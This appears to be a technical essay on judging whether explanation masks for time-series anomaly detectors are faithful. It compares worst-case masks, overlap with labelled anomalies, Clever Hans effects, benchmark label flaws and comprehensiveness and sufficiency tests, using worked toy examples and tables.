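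The same work gives an example in which a decision about an applicant has three necessary reasons: the failed interview, the SAT score together with the essay, and the grade average together with the essay. None of these is more *the* reason than the others. Worst-case masks can also tie. In the eight-step record, steps 4 and 5 are equally good places to disturb, and an optimiser that returns only one will leave the reader thinking the other matters less.

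Averaging the tied masks would make things worse. Among the three two-step masks that score 36, steps 3 and 6 each appear in two and steps 4 and 5 each appear in one, so the average weights for steps 3 to 6 are 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The window then becomes 2, 1, 1, 2 and scores 10, lower than the original 18. Sulem and colleagues respond to ties among counterfactuals by showing users a varied set of them, and a list of tied masks would serve readers better than an average.

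The score of 36 is also a problem because the original record never had it. It belongs to a record with a gap in the middle, such as 0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) reports a similar result in a real network, where keeping about 15% of a porcupine image gave a higher porcupine score than keeping all of it. A mask chosen to maximize the score may therefore not show what supports the score that the model actually gave.

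They avoid this by first choosing a target level, such as the original score, and then looking for the smallest area that reaches it. On the eight-step record with a target of 18, this search returns one step. No value of λ makes minimizing ARTA's printed loss single out that smallest sufficient set. The loss is 2λ − 36 for keeping two separate steps, λ − 18 for keeping one, and 0 for keeping none, so the two-step mask has the lowest loss for every λ below 18 and the empty mask has the lowest loss for every λ above it.

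### What the word "faithful" leaves open

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces disputes over faithfulness to this kind of ambiguity. An explanation can be checked for accuracy only if it makes a definite claim, and a set of marked features doesn't. A reader may take the marks to mean that the output depends on those features or that those features are enough to support the output. The paper therefore calls faithfulness an "incompletely specified" requirement.

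An evaluator makes three choices, which together form a faithfulness specification. She chooses the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model, a rule for counting each response for or against the explanation, and a way to combine these assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, with the parts of the input that the explanation marks removed, and counts a large fall in the model's score in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency keeps only the marked parts and counts a small fall in its favour. Other tests average over many alterations, or correlate the changes in the score with the weights in the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form, and each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

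A small model with four inputs shows how the rankings can conflict. Its score is 20 when all the inputs are present. Removing inputs 3 and 4 lowers the score by 19 points and removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 15, so comprehensiveness ranks an explanation that marks 3 and 4 higher. Keeping only 3 and 4 lowers the score by 14 points and keeping only 2 and 3 lowers it by 13, so sufficiency ranks 2 and 3 higher. Each test measures its own quantity without error, so more careful measurement wouldn't resolve the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that one has to ask which specification fits the use of the explanation.

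Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, which is calculated by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score that each input makes. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two inputs, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4. If the lender had that figure wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

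Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should always rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. The eight-step record has this structure, since removing any single step of the window never lowers the score. If we tested only for drops in the score after removing single steps, we would see no sign that anything in the window mattered.

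Choosing a baseline is part of choosing the comparisons. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) even says of the state that replaces a missing part that "it is the explanation". Its method fills each gap with a realistic generated stretch of signal. On one set of synthetic records, the method scored 0.87 for faithfulness when the test also used generated replacements, and −0.18 when the test used a neutral filler. In the eight-step example, changing the baseline from 0 to 3 moves the worst single replacement from inside the annotated window to step 1 or step 8, where a 3 creates an extra jump and raises the score to 27.

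How the explanation will be used can narrow this choice. For credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with one who only just qualified, because the notice should explain where the application fell short. By the same reasoning, an operator asking why an alarm rang would want a comparison with a record just below the threshold. ARTA's baseline, a flat line at each sensor's mean, better suits someone worried about sensors that freeze.

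The explanation also depends on whether a replacement value has to fit the readings around it. On a pump, motor current and pressure tend to rise together. Replacing the current alone creates a combination that may never occur, but it isolates how the detector uses the current. Drawing a current value that fits the pressure keeps the record realistic and gives each sensor credit for information they share. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two options in credit scoring and biological research and found that a different one worked better in each. Someone hardening a detector will usually want to replace each sensor's readings separately, because sensors can fail separately.

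### Worst cases and the rule against consulting the model

Shanklin and colleagues set four conditions on a specification:

- The evaluator may not consult the model's scores to select or reweight the comparisons, once the input and the explanation are given.
- The assessment may use the model only through its scores on the original and the altered input, and must depend on at least one of them.
- The combined result must depend only on the assessments and, where these are single numbers, must never fall when one of them improves.
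- The explanation has to affect either the comparisons or the assessment.

Measuring the overlap between a mask and an annotated window doesn't involve running the model. Under this framework's condition on assessment, it therefore can't count as a test of faithfulness, though it may be useful for other purposes.

The rule about selecting comparisons is harder for worst-case tests to meet. To estimate Robustness-S, the smallest change within a set that flips the decision, Hsieh and colleagues run an attack that queries the model at every step, so the model's responses determine which altered input the test ends up using. The rule forbids using the model this way, so their procedure appears to fall outside the framework.

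The definition of Robustness-S may fare better than the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues don't discuss worst-case criteria, but their conditions allow methods of combining assessments other than the average. An evaluator could list a large set of changes in advance, run the model on all of them, record the size of each change that flips the decision, and report the smallest. The model's responses would then affect the assessments but not the list. Such a list is easy to draw up for the eight-step record, which has only 16 versions to score. For a real detector, a list fixed in advance would miss most of the dangerous changes, which is why people use attacks. The framework therefore allows a worst case over changes listed in advance, but apparently not the adaptive search that makes worst cases practical to find.

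An evaluator can still assess an adversarial mask within the framework. The condition applies "given" the explanation, so it allows a mask that took thousands of detector queries to produce. Once the mask is fixed, the evaluator can remove the marked steps using only the mask and the baseline, without looking at any further scores, then run the detector once and assess the result. Comparing this result with those of masks produced in other ways may still be unfair, because the search may have already run the same test.

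The assessment has to match the claim. Comprehensiveness rewards a fall in the detector's score, so it would penalise a mask for marking step 4, whose replacement raises the score. To test the claim that altering the marked steps raises the score most, the assessment should measure the rise. Steps 4 and 5 then correctly tie for first among the single steps. A test that measures the size of a change in either direction would also rank them first, but it wouldn't show whether replacing the marked steps raised or lowered the score.

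### What could move the score and what produced it

There is a good case for explaining sensitivity for its own sake. Suppose a second detector adds up the readings and multiplies the total by 1.5. The eight-step record adds up to 12, so this detector also gives it 18. If step 4 drops out and reads 0, the original detector's score doubles to 36, while the second detector's falls to 13.5. The score of 18 alone doesn't show whether a detector reacts to jumps or to high levels, but changing one reading does. A detector's responses to nearby records are as much a fact about it as its score for this one, and an account that omitted them would leave out most of what it does.

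Sensitivity can also show that a classifier relies on something being absent. Hsieh and colleagues show a handwritten 2 for which their method marks some empty areas as well as parts of the stroke. Ink in those areas would turn the digit into a 0, an 8 or a 9, so the classifier's answer depends on their being blank. Methods that identify only the visible parts supporting the answer tend to miss this. Hsieh and colleagues hold that if a small change to a feature has a large effect, the feature must be relevant in some way.

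The main reply comes from Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. They observe that sensitivity in its simplest form, the squared slope of the output with respect to each input, explains a variation in the output and not its value. For a network that detects cars, sensitivity shows "what makes this image more/less a car", when the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car. They describe relevance as a product of sensitivity and presence, so an input counts only if it is present and the model reacts to it.

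The eight-step record shows how far these quantities can diverge:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared slope of the score | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Rise when replaced by 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share of the score | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows both measure sensitivity, but they share no steps. Tiny changes matter at the edges of the window, where they make a jump larger or smaller, while full replacement matters in the middle, where it creates new jumps. A claim that a mask shows "the detector's sensitivity" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the size and kind of change.

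Step 4 is the clearest case for the reply. It enters the score only through its differences from steps 3 and 5, and both are zero. Adding it before both neighbours raises the score by 18, adding it after one of them changes nothing, and adding it after both lowers the score by 18. These cases are equally common, so its Shapley share is also zero. The worst-case search marks step 4 because a reading of 3 there keeps the block unbroken. An operator who opened the record at step 4 to find out why the alarm went off would see a steady signal.

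The Shapley shares also omit one side of each jump. Steps 2 and 7 receive no credit because their readings are 0, which is the baseline. For this detector, one can skip the division into steps and report the two jumps, which add 9 each. A trained network's score has no such list of terms, so any account of what produced it will depend on a rule for dividing it up. This weakens the reply somewhat, since "what produced the score" needs specifying just as much as sensitivity does, but the two questions are still different.

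A more practical objection applies to ARTA. If the alarm has already gone off, the score is above the threshold, so the generator's search for a higher score can't change the decision. The marked steps therefore can't be the most influential for that decision in the sense of being able to reverse it. The same search is much more informative on a normal window, because a higher score could cross the threshold and cause a false alarm. Hojjati and Armanfard train the generator on normal windows, where the search is relevant to what someone hardening a detector would want to know.

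If the masks are read as the prose of *ARTA* suggests, the claim that best fits them is a fairly narrow one about the model: replacing the marked time steps with each sensor's mean raises this detector's score more than replacing any other set of similar size that the generator could find. An operator who reads this as the reason for an alarm needs further evidence that the marked steps helped to produce the score.

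## Comparing the mask with annotated anomalies

If a record is labelled, the quickest way to check a mask seems to be to measure how much it overlaps the annotated window. This requires no baseline and no further runs of the detector. Hojjati and Armanfard accept that their masks may cover only part of the window, and they attribute this to the masks explaining the detector rather than the fault. Whether that defence works depends on what overlap can measure.

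### Overlap on the eight-step record

Precision is the share of the marked steps that lie inside the annotated window. Recall is the share of the window that the mask marks. Intersection over union divides the number of steps in both by the number in either, so it falls when the mask misses part of the window or marks steps outside it. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) compares saliency maps with the outlines of objects in photographs and also counts peak hits, a measure known as the pointing game. A peak hit requires only that the map's highest value lands on the object.

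In the eight-step record, the annotated window is steps 3 to 6:

| Marked steps | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 6 and 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| All eight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The masks in the top two rows are worst cases, since keeping only steps 3 and 5 or replacing step 4 doubles the detector's score to 36. Both masks lie entirely within the four-step window, but their overlap with it is low because they are small. A one-step mask can cover at most a quarter of the window and a two-step mask at most half, so both have the highest intersection over union possible for their size. Any search that limits mask size also limits intersection over union, regardless of the detector.

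The whole score of 18 comes from two jumps, one between steps 2 and 3 and the other between steps 6 and 7. The mask that marks these four steps describes what produced the score better than any other mask in the table, yet it has a lower overlap with the annotation than a mask that marks every step.

The numbers should also be compared with chance. Half of this record is anomalous, so a single step picked at random gives a peak hit half the time. Of the 28 possible two-step masks, 6 lie entirely inside the window, so a random two-step mask has perfect precision about one time in five. A peak hit would mean much more in a long record where only one step in a hundred is anomalous.

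Masks with weights between 0 and 1 need a cut-off as well, unless one compares the weights directly. Suppose a mask gives step 4 a weight of 0.9, steps 3 and 5 a weight of 0.6, and the rest 0.2. A cut-off of 0.8 keeps only step 4 and gives an intersection over union of 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 adds steps 3 and 5 and raises it to 0.75, while a cut-off of 0.1 marks the whole record and lowers it to 0.5.

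The overlap also depends on whether one marks the replaced steps or the kept ones. The altered record 0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 can come from replacing step 4 or from keeping steps 3, 5 and 6. Marking the replaced step gives an overlap of 0.25, and marking the kept steps gives 0.75. ARTA's equations and prose are inconsistent about what a high weight means, so an overlap figure for its masks would be ambiguous in the same way.

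### ARTA's evidence that its masks are not locations

The paper gives no such figure, although all ten of its datasets have labels. It offers a handful of pictures and an indirect experiment.

Hojjati and Armanfard point out that the red regions on sharp transitions in the pictures sometimes cover only part of the annotated window. In the table's terms, that would be high precision and low recall, as with steps 3 and 5. But there are too few examples to establish a pattern, and a rule that marks the largest jumps in each window might produce similar pictures without running the detector.

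The experiment compares three anomaly scores, two of which use the mask. The ordinary score is the mean reconstruction error. The mask-weighted score multiplies the error at each time step by the mask's weight before averaging. The sensitivity gap is the ordinary error minus the error between the original window and the detector's reconstruction of the masked window. Hojjati and Armanfard grade all three with VUS-PR, the volume under a surface of precision and recall over all alarm thresholds and all widths of a tolerance zone around the labels, where 1 is perfect.

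| Dataset | Detector alone | Mask-weighted | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATSv2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Daphnet | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Exathlon | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| GECCO | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LTDB | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| MITDB | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| OPP | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| PSM | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| SMD | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| SVDB | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

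Weighting by the mask lowers the result on eight datasets, leaves it unchanged on CATSv2 and nearly doubles it on OPP. Hojjati and Armanfard conclude that the masks are "not suitable as standalone anomaly detectors or localization signals".

The experiment never compares a mask with a label, and several things besides the mask's accuracy affect the outcome. Weighting by a mask that marked the fault in anomalous windows and nothing in normal ones should help, because it would remove false alarms. But a mask with a weight of 0.5 everywhere would tie with the detector on all ten datasets while containing no information about location, because it would halve every score without changing their order, and VUS-PR depends only on the order. The tie on CATSv2 could come from a similarly uninformative mask.

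The mask's total weight affects the score, as does where that weight falls. If two windows have the same errors but one mask's weights are three times as large, that window's weighted score is three times as high. A generator that located the fault well but marked just as much in every normal window might still do badly at detection. If low weights mark the steps that the generator replaced, as they do in the paper's blending formula, multiplying the errors by the mask reduces the contribution of those steps.

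In the miniature pump example, the sensitivity gap ranks a healthy record as more anomalous than the faulty one under both masks. The faulty record has an ordinary error of 0.33. With the mask that keeps minutes 3 and 4, its second error is 1.83, so the gap is −1.5. With the mask that replaces minutes 2 and 5, its second error is 0.83, so the gap is −0.5. A healthy record with a steady reading of 2 has a gap of 0 under any mask. The gap's poor average of 0.16 may therefore be due more to its formula than to where the masks lie.

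The results on OPP, a set of recordings of human activity, are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Without OPP, the averages would be 0.41 for the detector and 0.33 for the mask-weighted score, a clear loss. On OPP, however, the masks raise the result from 0.35 to 0.69, which is hard to explain if they carry no useful information about location. Hojjati and Armanfard suggest that OPP's anomalies closely resemble normal movement and leave only small reconstruction errors, which the mask brings out. If so, the masks do help to find labelled anomalies on at least one dataset. Alternatively, the generator may just produce heavier masks for the anomalous windows. Shuffling each mask's weights in time would help distinguish these explanations, since a result that stayed near 0.69 would show that the position of the weights hardly mattered.

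Even clear evidence that the masks fail to localise the annotated anomalies would not show that they are faithful. A random mask would also usually fail to match the annotated window. In the eight-step record, a mask over step 3 and a mask over step 4 have the same precision, recall and intersection over union, but only replacing step 4 changes the score. The argument that adversarial masks need not match the labels removes an objection to them, but evidence that they are faithful has to come from the detector.

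### A mask with another purpose, or a bad mask

According to *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024), a successful explanation depends on an accurate model, a faithful explainer that meets the user's needs, and a user who understands the result. A mismatch between the mask and an annotated window can come from a failure in any of these, or from errors in the labels.

The least worrying reason for a mismatch is that the mask correctly shows what the detector relied on, which may not be where the fault is. Image researchers know this well, because many of them have used saliency maps to avoid drawing object outlines by hand. A classifier may recognise an aeroplane by its wings, in which case a good explanation leaves out the fuselage. Somani and Prasad compared nine explanation methods on one fixed classifier. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the average intersection over union with the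 true outlines ranged from 0.40 to 0.71, depending on the method. Since the classifier relied on the same features throughout, these differences come from the methods, each of which has its own way of altering the input or tracing the output back to it.

They still got good outlines from the maps by combining several and passing the brightest and darkest points to a separate segmentation model, which filled in whole objects almost as accurately as a system trained on complete outlines. They attribute this accuracy to the segmentation model rather than the maps. A similar method works on the eight-step record. Starting from step 4 and adding every adjoining step with the same reading gives steps 3 to 6, which raises the overlap from 0.25 to 1. The extended mask locates the anomaly exactly, but it is no longer a worst case because replacing all four steps lowers the score.

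A mask can also be wrong regardless of the labels. For example, a generator meant to find the most damaging single replacement would be wrong if it returned step 3. ARTA's generator may make such errors on faulty windows because it was trained only on normal ones. Somani and Prasad found that small changes to the image or a new random seed can move the region that some methods highlight. They also found that the regions highlighted by two popular methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, often had an overlap of less than 0.4 on the same photographs.

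That disagreement alone doesn't show that either method failed, because the two methods measure different things. Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not as proof that a map is right. Disagreement between two runs of the same search is more informative. Two masks of equal size are tied if they move the score equally far, but if one moves it much further, the other mask was wrong.

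### A detector that relies on the wrong features

A faithful mask can miss the fault when the detector relies on something else. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to people's unintended gestures. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, set out to measure how common it is.

They trained three kinds of detector on normal images. One scores an image by its distance from the normal examples, one is an autoencoder, and one measures distance among features that a neural network has extracted. The test images were handwritten digits with 15 kinds of distortion and photographs of 15 types of product, some with manufacturing defects. Both collections make it possible to say which pixels are anomalous. To explain a detector, Kauffmann and colleagues passed its score backwards through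 its layers, dividing it among the pixels at each stage. They then calculated

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the chance that the detector ranks a random anomalous image above a random normal one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the explanation and the annotated pixels, which is 1 when the two maps are proportional and 0 when they share no pixels. With both accuracies scaled to a maximum of 100, the highest Clever Hans score was 76, for the feature-based detector on toothbrushes. Its detection accuracy was 96.4, but its explanation accuracy was only about 20.

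The autoencoder scored 69 on bottles. In one photograph taken from above, a large contamination is in the middle of the bottle, but the explanation highlights fine details around the rim. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the autoencoder could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal patterns at the edge. They also attribute the other failures to the models' structure. In images with very many pixels, for instance, the distance-based detector behaves much like a measure of distance from the average normal image, so ordinary stripes in a piece of wood affect its score more than the small holes that are the actual defect.

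A mismatch can be blamed on the detector only if the explanation is faithful. For the eight-step detector, the same formula gives different scores depending on the mask. The detector scores the faulty record 18 and a flat healthy one 0, so its detection accuracy on the pair is perfect. Its Clever Hans score is 0 with a mask over the whole window, 0.29 with a mask over steps 3 and 5, and 0.5 with a mask over step 4. Each mask is a correct answer to some question about the detector, so a high Clever Hans score computed from an adversarial mask might reflect only what the search was designed to find.

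It is also debatable which features count as wrong. In the 2020 experiments, one digit had its whole interior turned from white to black, but the autoencoder's explanation marked only the contour. The eight-step detector similarly relies on the edges of a block, which works as long as every fault has an edge inside the record.

A follow-up therefore provides better evidence, because it tested the suspicion by changing the data. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined a detector that compares each product photograph with its nearest normal neighbours. Its explanations put most of the weight on the defects and some on the background. When they broke the explanations down by spatial frequency, they found that the background part came mostly from very fine detail unrelated to the defects. They then switched to a better method of shrinking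 the photographs that smooths away such detail. Over five product types, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The image quality had improved and the defects were still there, so this drop is hard to explain unless the detector depended on the fine detail. It also shows that an explanation can overlap well with the defects even when the detector is flawed. Most of the explanation lay on the defects, so someone who checked only its position, and not the kind of detail the detector used, could easily have judged the detector sound.

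### Labels that are wrong or serve another purpose

Sometimes the annotated window is itself wrong. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the most popular benchmarks and found labels that are hard to defend. One Yahoo series has a flat stretch labeled partly anomalous and partly normal, although nothing changes within it. In another, two nearly identical dropouts have different labels. A NASA series freezes three times in the same way, but only one freeze is labeled an anomaly.

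A widely used dataset of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events equally deserving of a label, including Independence Day, Labor Day and street protests. They also attribute the marathon anomaly to the clocks going back on the same day. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would get no credit, and a mask that explained that detector perfectly would have no overlap with the labels. Wu and Keogh concede that the creators of these datasets may have had information that isn't in the data, but they consider several cases too clear for that to be a likely explanation.

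A mask can match the labeled anomalies without describing the detector. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series with one line of code each, typically one that flags unusually large changes between successive readings. On data like this, any mask that highlights jumps will tend to match the labels.

ARTA's ten datasets come from TSB-AD, a later benchmark intended to fix such faults. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), TSB-AD's curators removed series with labelling errors, biases or too little context to recognise the anomaly. *PaAno* (2026) uses the benchmark for similar reasons, noting that some labelled points in several common datasets are indistinguishable from normal data. Labelling errors are therefore a less plausible explanation for mismatches between ARTA's masks and the labels than they would have been on the older datasets. However, curation doesn't settle what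 a correct label should mark.

Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020) designed one of the ten, *Exathlon*, around that question. They ran data-processing jobs on a computer cluster for two and a half months and deliberately disturbed some of them, for example by flooding a job with input or using up the processors. For each of 97 anomalies, they recorded two intervals. The root-cause interval typically covers the disturbance itself. The extended effect interval starts immediately afterwards and ends when the important measurements return to normal or the job crashes. People set the end of the effect interval by hand, using knowledge of the system. When a worker process failed, the cluster restarted it after about 10 seconds, but the two intervals together lasted 23 minutes on average and 2.8 hours in one case.

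The choice of interval can reverse a comparison between masks. Suppose the cause in the eight-step record was active in steps 3 and 4, and steps 5 and 6 are its after-effects:

| Labels used | Overlap of steps 3 and 5 | Overlap of step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect, steps 3 to 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cause only, steps 3 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Effect only, steps 5 and 6 | 0.33 | 0 |

The two masks and the detector are the same in every row. Jacob and colleagues count a detection anywhere in the combined interval, and they vary how much of it a detector must find. At their most lenient level, one flagged step is enough for a recall of 1. A stricter level gives credit in proportion to coverage, which would be 0.5 for steps 3 and 5. Their strictest level requires exactly one continuous alarm for each anomaly, so steps 3 and 5 would get 0 because of the gap between them. That rule makes sense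 for an operator who doesn't want two alarms about one event, but not for an explanation, because the gap is what doubled the detector's score.

Sørbø and Ruocco recommend choosing test data whose labelling strategy matches the output wanted from the detector. The same advice applies to explanations, but no ordinary set of labels fits a worst-case mask, because people label events, not the places where a model is fragile.

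### The case for scoring explanations against labels

Many researchers still grade explanations against labeled anomalies, and for good reasons. SHAD, a storage-cluster benchmark by Stanzione and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt for time series. Each record tracks 171 measurements, from processor load to the speed of individual disks. An engineer who gets an alarm can't inspect all of them and needs to know which component to repair. Stanzione and colleagues therefore define explainability as the ability to show "which components of the input contribute to the detected anomaly". They complain that earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether a detector noticed an anomaly, and had labels too coarse to test whether it could identify the affected part.

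The experimenters caused each failure themselves, so nobody has to guess the right answer afterwards. Their labels also don't depend on a baseline or on any response from the detector. This matters particularly for adversarial masks, because it means a method can't do well merely because its search optimised the quantity that the test measures.

As a baseline, Stanzione and colleagues took three models that detected anomalies well: OmniAnomaly, which reconstructs its input; a convolutional network (CNN), which forecasts the next values; and KMeansAD, which measures the distance to clusters of typical behaviour. For each model, they ranked the 171 measurements by how much each contributed to the anomaly score. They graded the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives each labelled measurement less credit the further down the list it appears. A perfect ranking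 scores 1.

| Failure | Labelled measurements, on average | Random order | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| One server | 47 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Storage software on one server | 47 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Storage software on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

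The rankings are hardly better than random order, and several are worse. OmniAnomaly's 0.60 in the last row is only slightly above the chance level of 0.57, which is high because about 59% of the measurements are labeled. Stanzione and colleagues conclude that a detector can be accurate and still be of little use for diagnosis. For an engineer with a broken disk, that finding matters most, since showing that the rankings are faithful to the detector would not make them more helpful.

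However, the result is much weaker evidence about whether the rankings describe the detectors. When an anomaly score is the sum of one error per measurement, ranking measurements by error correctly shows how much each contributed to the score, even if the ranking comes no closer to the root cause than chance. The labels cover only the attacked component, so the detectors may also be responding to real consequences of the failure elsewhere in the cluster. Stanzione and colleagues tested only this simple attribution by error and left more refined methods to later work.

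They also propose training explanation methods on SHAD's labels. This could produce a valuable diagnostic tool, but a tool trained to reproduce the labels might identify the broken disk without using the detector at all. Its output would then be the same whether the detector had responded to the disk or to something unrelated.

SHAD's 171 measurements can't be used to check how ARTA's masks rank sensors, because ARTA gives all sensors the same weight at each time step. SHAD's time labels could be used, and some of its records would make a good test of whether a mask reflects the detector's behaviour or only the timing of the event. In 16 of the 46 experiments with failed storage software, a bug also stopped the affected server's monitoring program from recording other measurements. Stanzione and colleagues fixed the bug, repeated the experiments and kept both versions. In the faulty version,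 a detector could raise the alarm because readings were missing, and a mask over the right hours would still appear correct. In the repeat, the software fails at the same point in the schedule but the readings are present. If the detector's behaviour changes between the two versions while the mask stays on the same window, the mask reflects the event rather than the detector.

### Diagnosing a mismatch

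The checks that need only the mask and the labels are cheap, so it makes sense to do them before blaming the detector.

1. Write down what the mask claims to show and whether its high weights mark what was kept or replaced. Then work out the highest overlap that a mask of its size could reach. A mask over step 4 of the eight-step record is already at its ceiling of 0.25, so there is no mismatch to explain.
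2. Compare the overlap with that of random masks of the same size, and with a rule that marks the largest jumps. If the mask does no better than these, its overlap is no sign that it has found the event.
3. Plot the readings next to the labels. Look for unlabelled stretches that resemble the labelled one, and find out whether the boundaries mark the cause, the effects or both. If they don't suit the claim, recompute the overlap with ones that do, or drop the comparison.
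4. Search again for a mask of the same size on the same record, with the same baseline. If the new mask moves the score clearly further in the intended direction, the original mask was wrong and can't count as evidence about the detector.
5. If the mask and the labels both hold up, change the feature that the detector seems to depend on while leaving the fault in place, and see whether it still raises the alarm. For the pump, that means a record with a vibration of 5 in all six minutes, where the bearing is failing but the jump has gone. The toy detector scores it 0.

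## Testing the mask by altering the input

Overlap with labels can't show whether a mask describes the detector, because computing it doesn't involve running the detector. The standard faithfulness tests remove the marked parts of the input, or keep only those parts, and record the effect on the detector's score. On the eight-step record, the two best-known tests lead to opposite conclusions about whether the worst-case mask is faithful.

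### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced both tests in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that highlight the words behind an answer.

For an anomaly detector, the procedure takes three runs. Score the original record to get A(x). Replace the marked steps S with the baseline and score the result, A(x∖S). Then go back to the original, replace everything except the marked steps, and score that, A(x[S]). The two measures are

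comprehensiveness = A(x) − A(x∖S)

sufficiency = A(x) − A(x[S])

A mask does well if its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low.

In the language tests, the score is the probability of the answer that the model gave. Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis to scores of this kind, where a higher value means more support for the output being explained. For other scores, they note, one has to specify which changes count in favour of the explanation. An anomaly score fits the formulas when the output is an alarm. When the detector stays silent, a high score counts against its verdict, so the signs have to be reversed. A worst-case mask in ARTA's sense should raise the score whether or not there was an alarm, so the matching measure is

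rise = A(x∖S) − A(x)

This is comprehensiveness with the opposite sign. Anyone running the test has to choose between the two before seeing the results, or any large change can count as success. Using only the size of the change doesn't solve the problem. On the eight-step record, removing the whole window lowers the score from 18 to 0 and removing steps 3 and 5 raises it from 18 to 36, yet both changes have size 18. *NVExplain* (2026) uses only the size, which makes sense there because it explains forecasts, and a higher forecast is no better or worse than a lower one.

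With the signs kept, five masks compare as follows:

| Marked steps | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 36 | −18 | 36 | −18 |
| 4 | 36 | −18 | 18 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 6 and 7 | 18 | 0 | 36 | −18 |
| 1 and 8 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The whole window ranks first on comprehensiveness, while the worst-case mask on steps 3 and 5 ties for last. That mask ranks below the mask on steps 1 and 8, although changing those two healthy steps to the baseline has no effect. On sufficiency, the mask on steps 3 and 5 ties for first, ahead of the whole window.

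### What the reversal means

The worst-case mask could be called faithful based on its sufficiency or unfaithful based on its comprehensiveness. Both figures would be correct because the tests check different claims. A comprehensiveness of −18 refutes the claim that the alarm depended on the presence of steps 3 and 5, but it is consistent with the claim that the detector is sensitive to losing them, which predicts that the score rises when they are removed.

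The good result on sufficiency is weaker than it looks, because the two isolated steps double the original score instead of preserving it, and the formula counts this overshoot as better. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) instead counts a sufficiency closer to zero as better, although it measures accuracy after retraining on the highlights rather than the score on one input. By that standard, the whole window is perfect, and steps 3 and 5 are as far from zero as the irrelevant steps 1 and 8. The window then does better on both tests, so they no longer disagree.

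The convention for overshoot rarely matters for a classifier that is already 95% sure, since the probability can rise by only five points. But anomaly scores usually have no upper limit, so a search that maximises the score can raise it much further. A report on an adversarial mask should therefore give the three scores (18, 36 and 36 here) as well as the differences, so that readers can see any overshoot.

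### Deletion and insertion curves

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each depend on a cut-off between marked and unmarked steps. Deletion and insertion curves avoid the cut-off by using the whole ranking. A deletion curve plots the detector's score as parts of the input are replaced with the baseline one after another, from highest-ranked to lowest, until none of the original input remains. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the parts in the same order. The usual summary is the area under each curve. For an explanation of an alarm, a good ranking makes the score drop early during deletion and recover early during insertion, so the deletion area is small and the insertion area is large.

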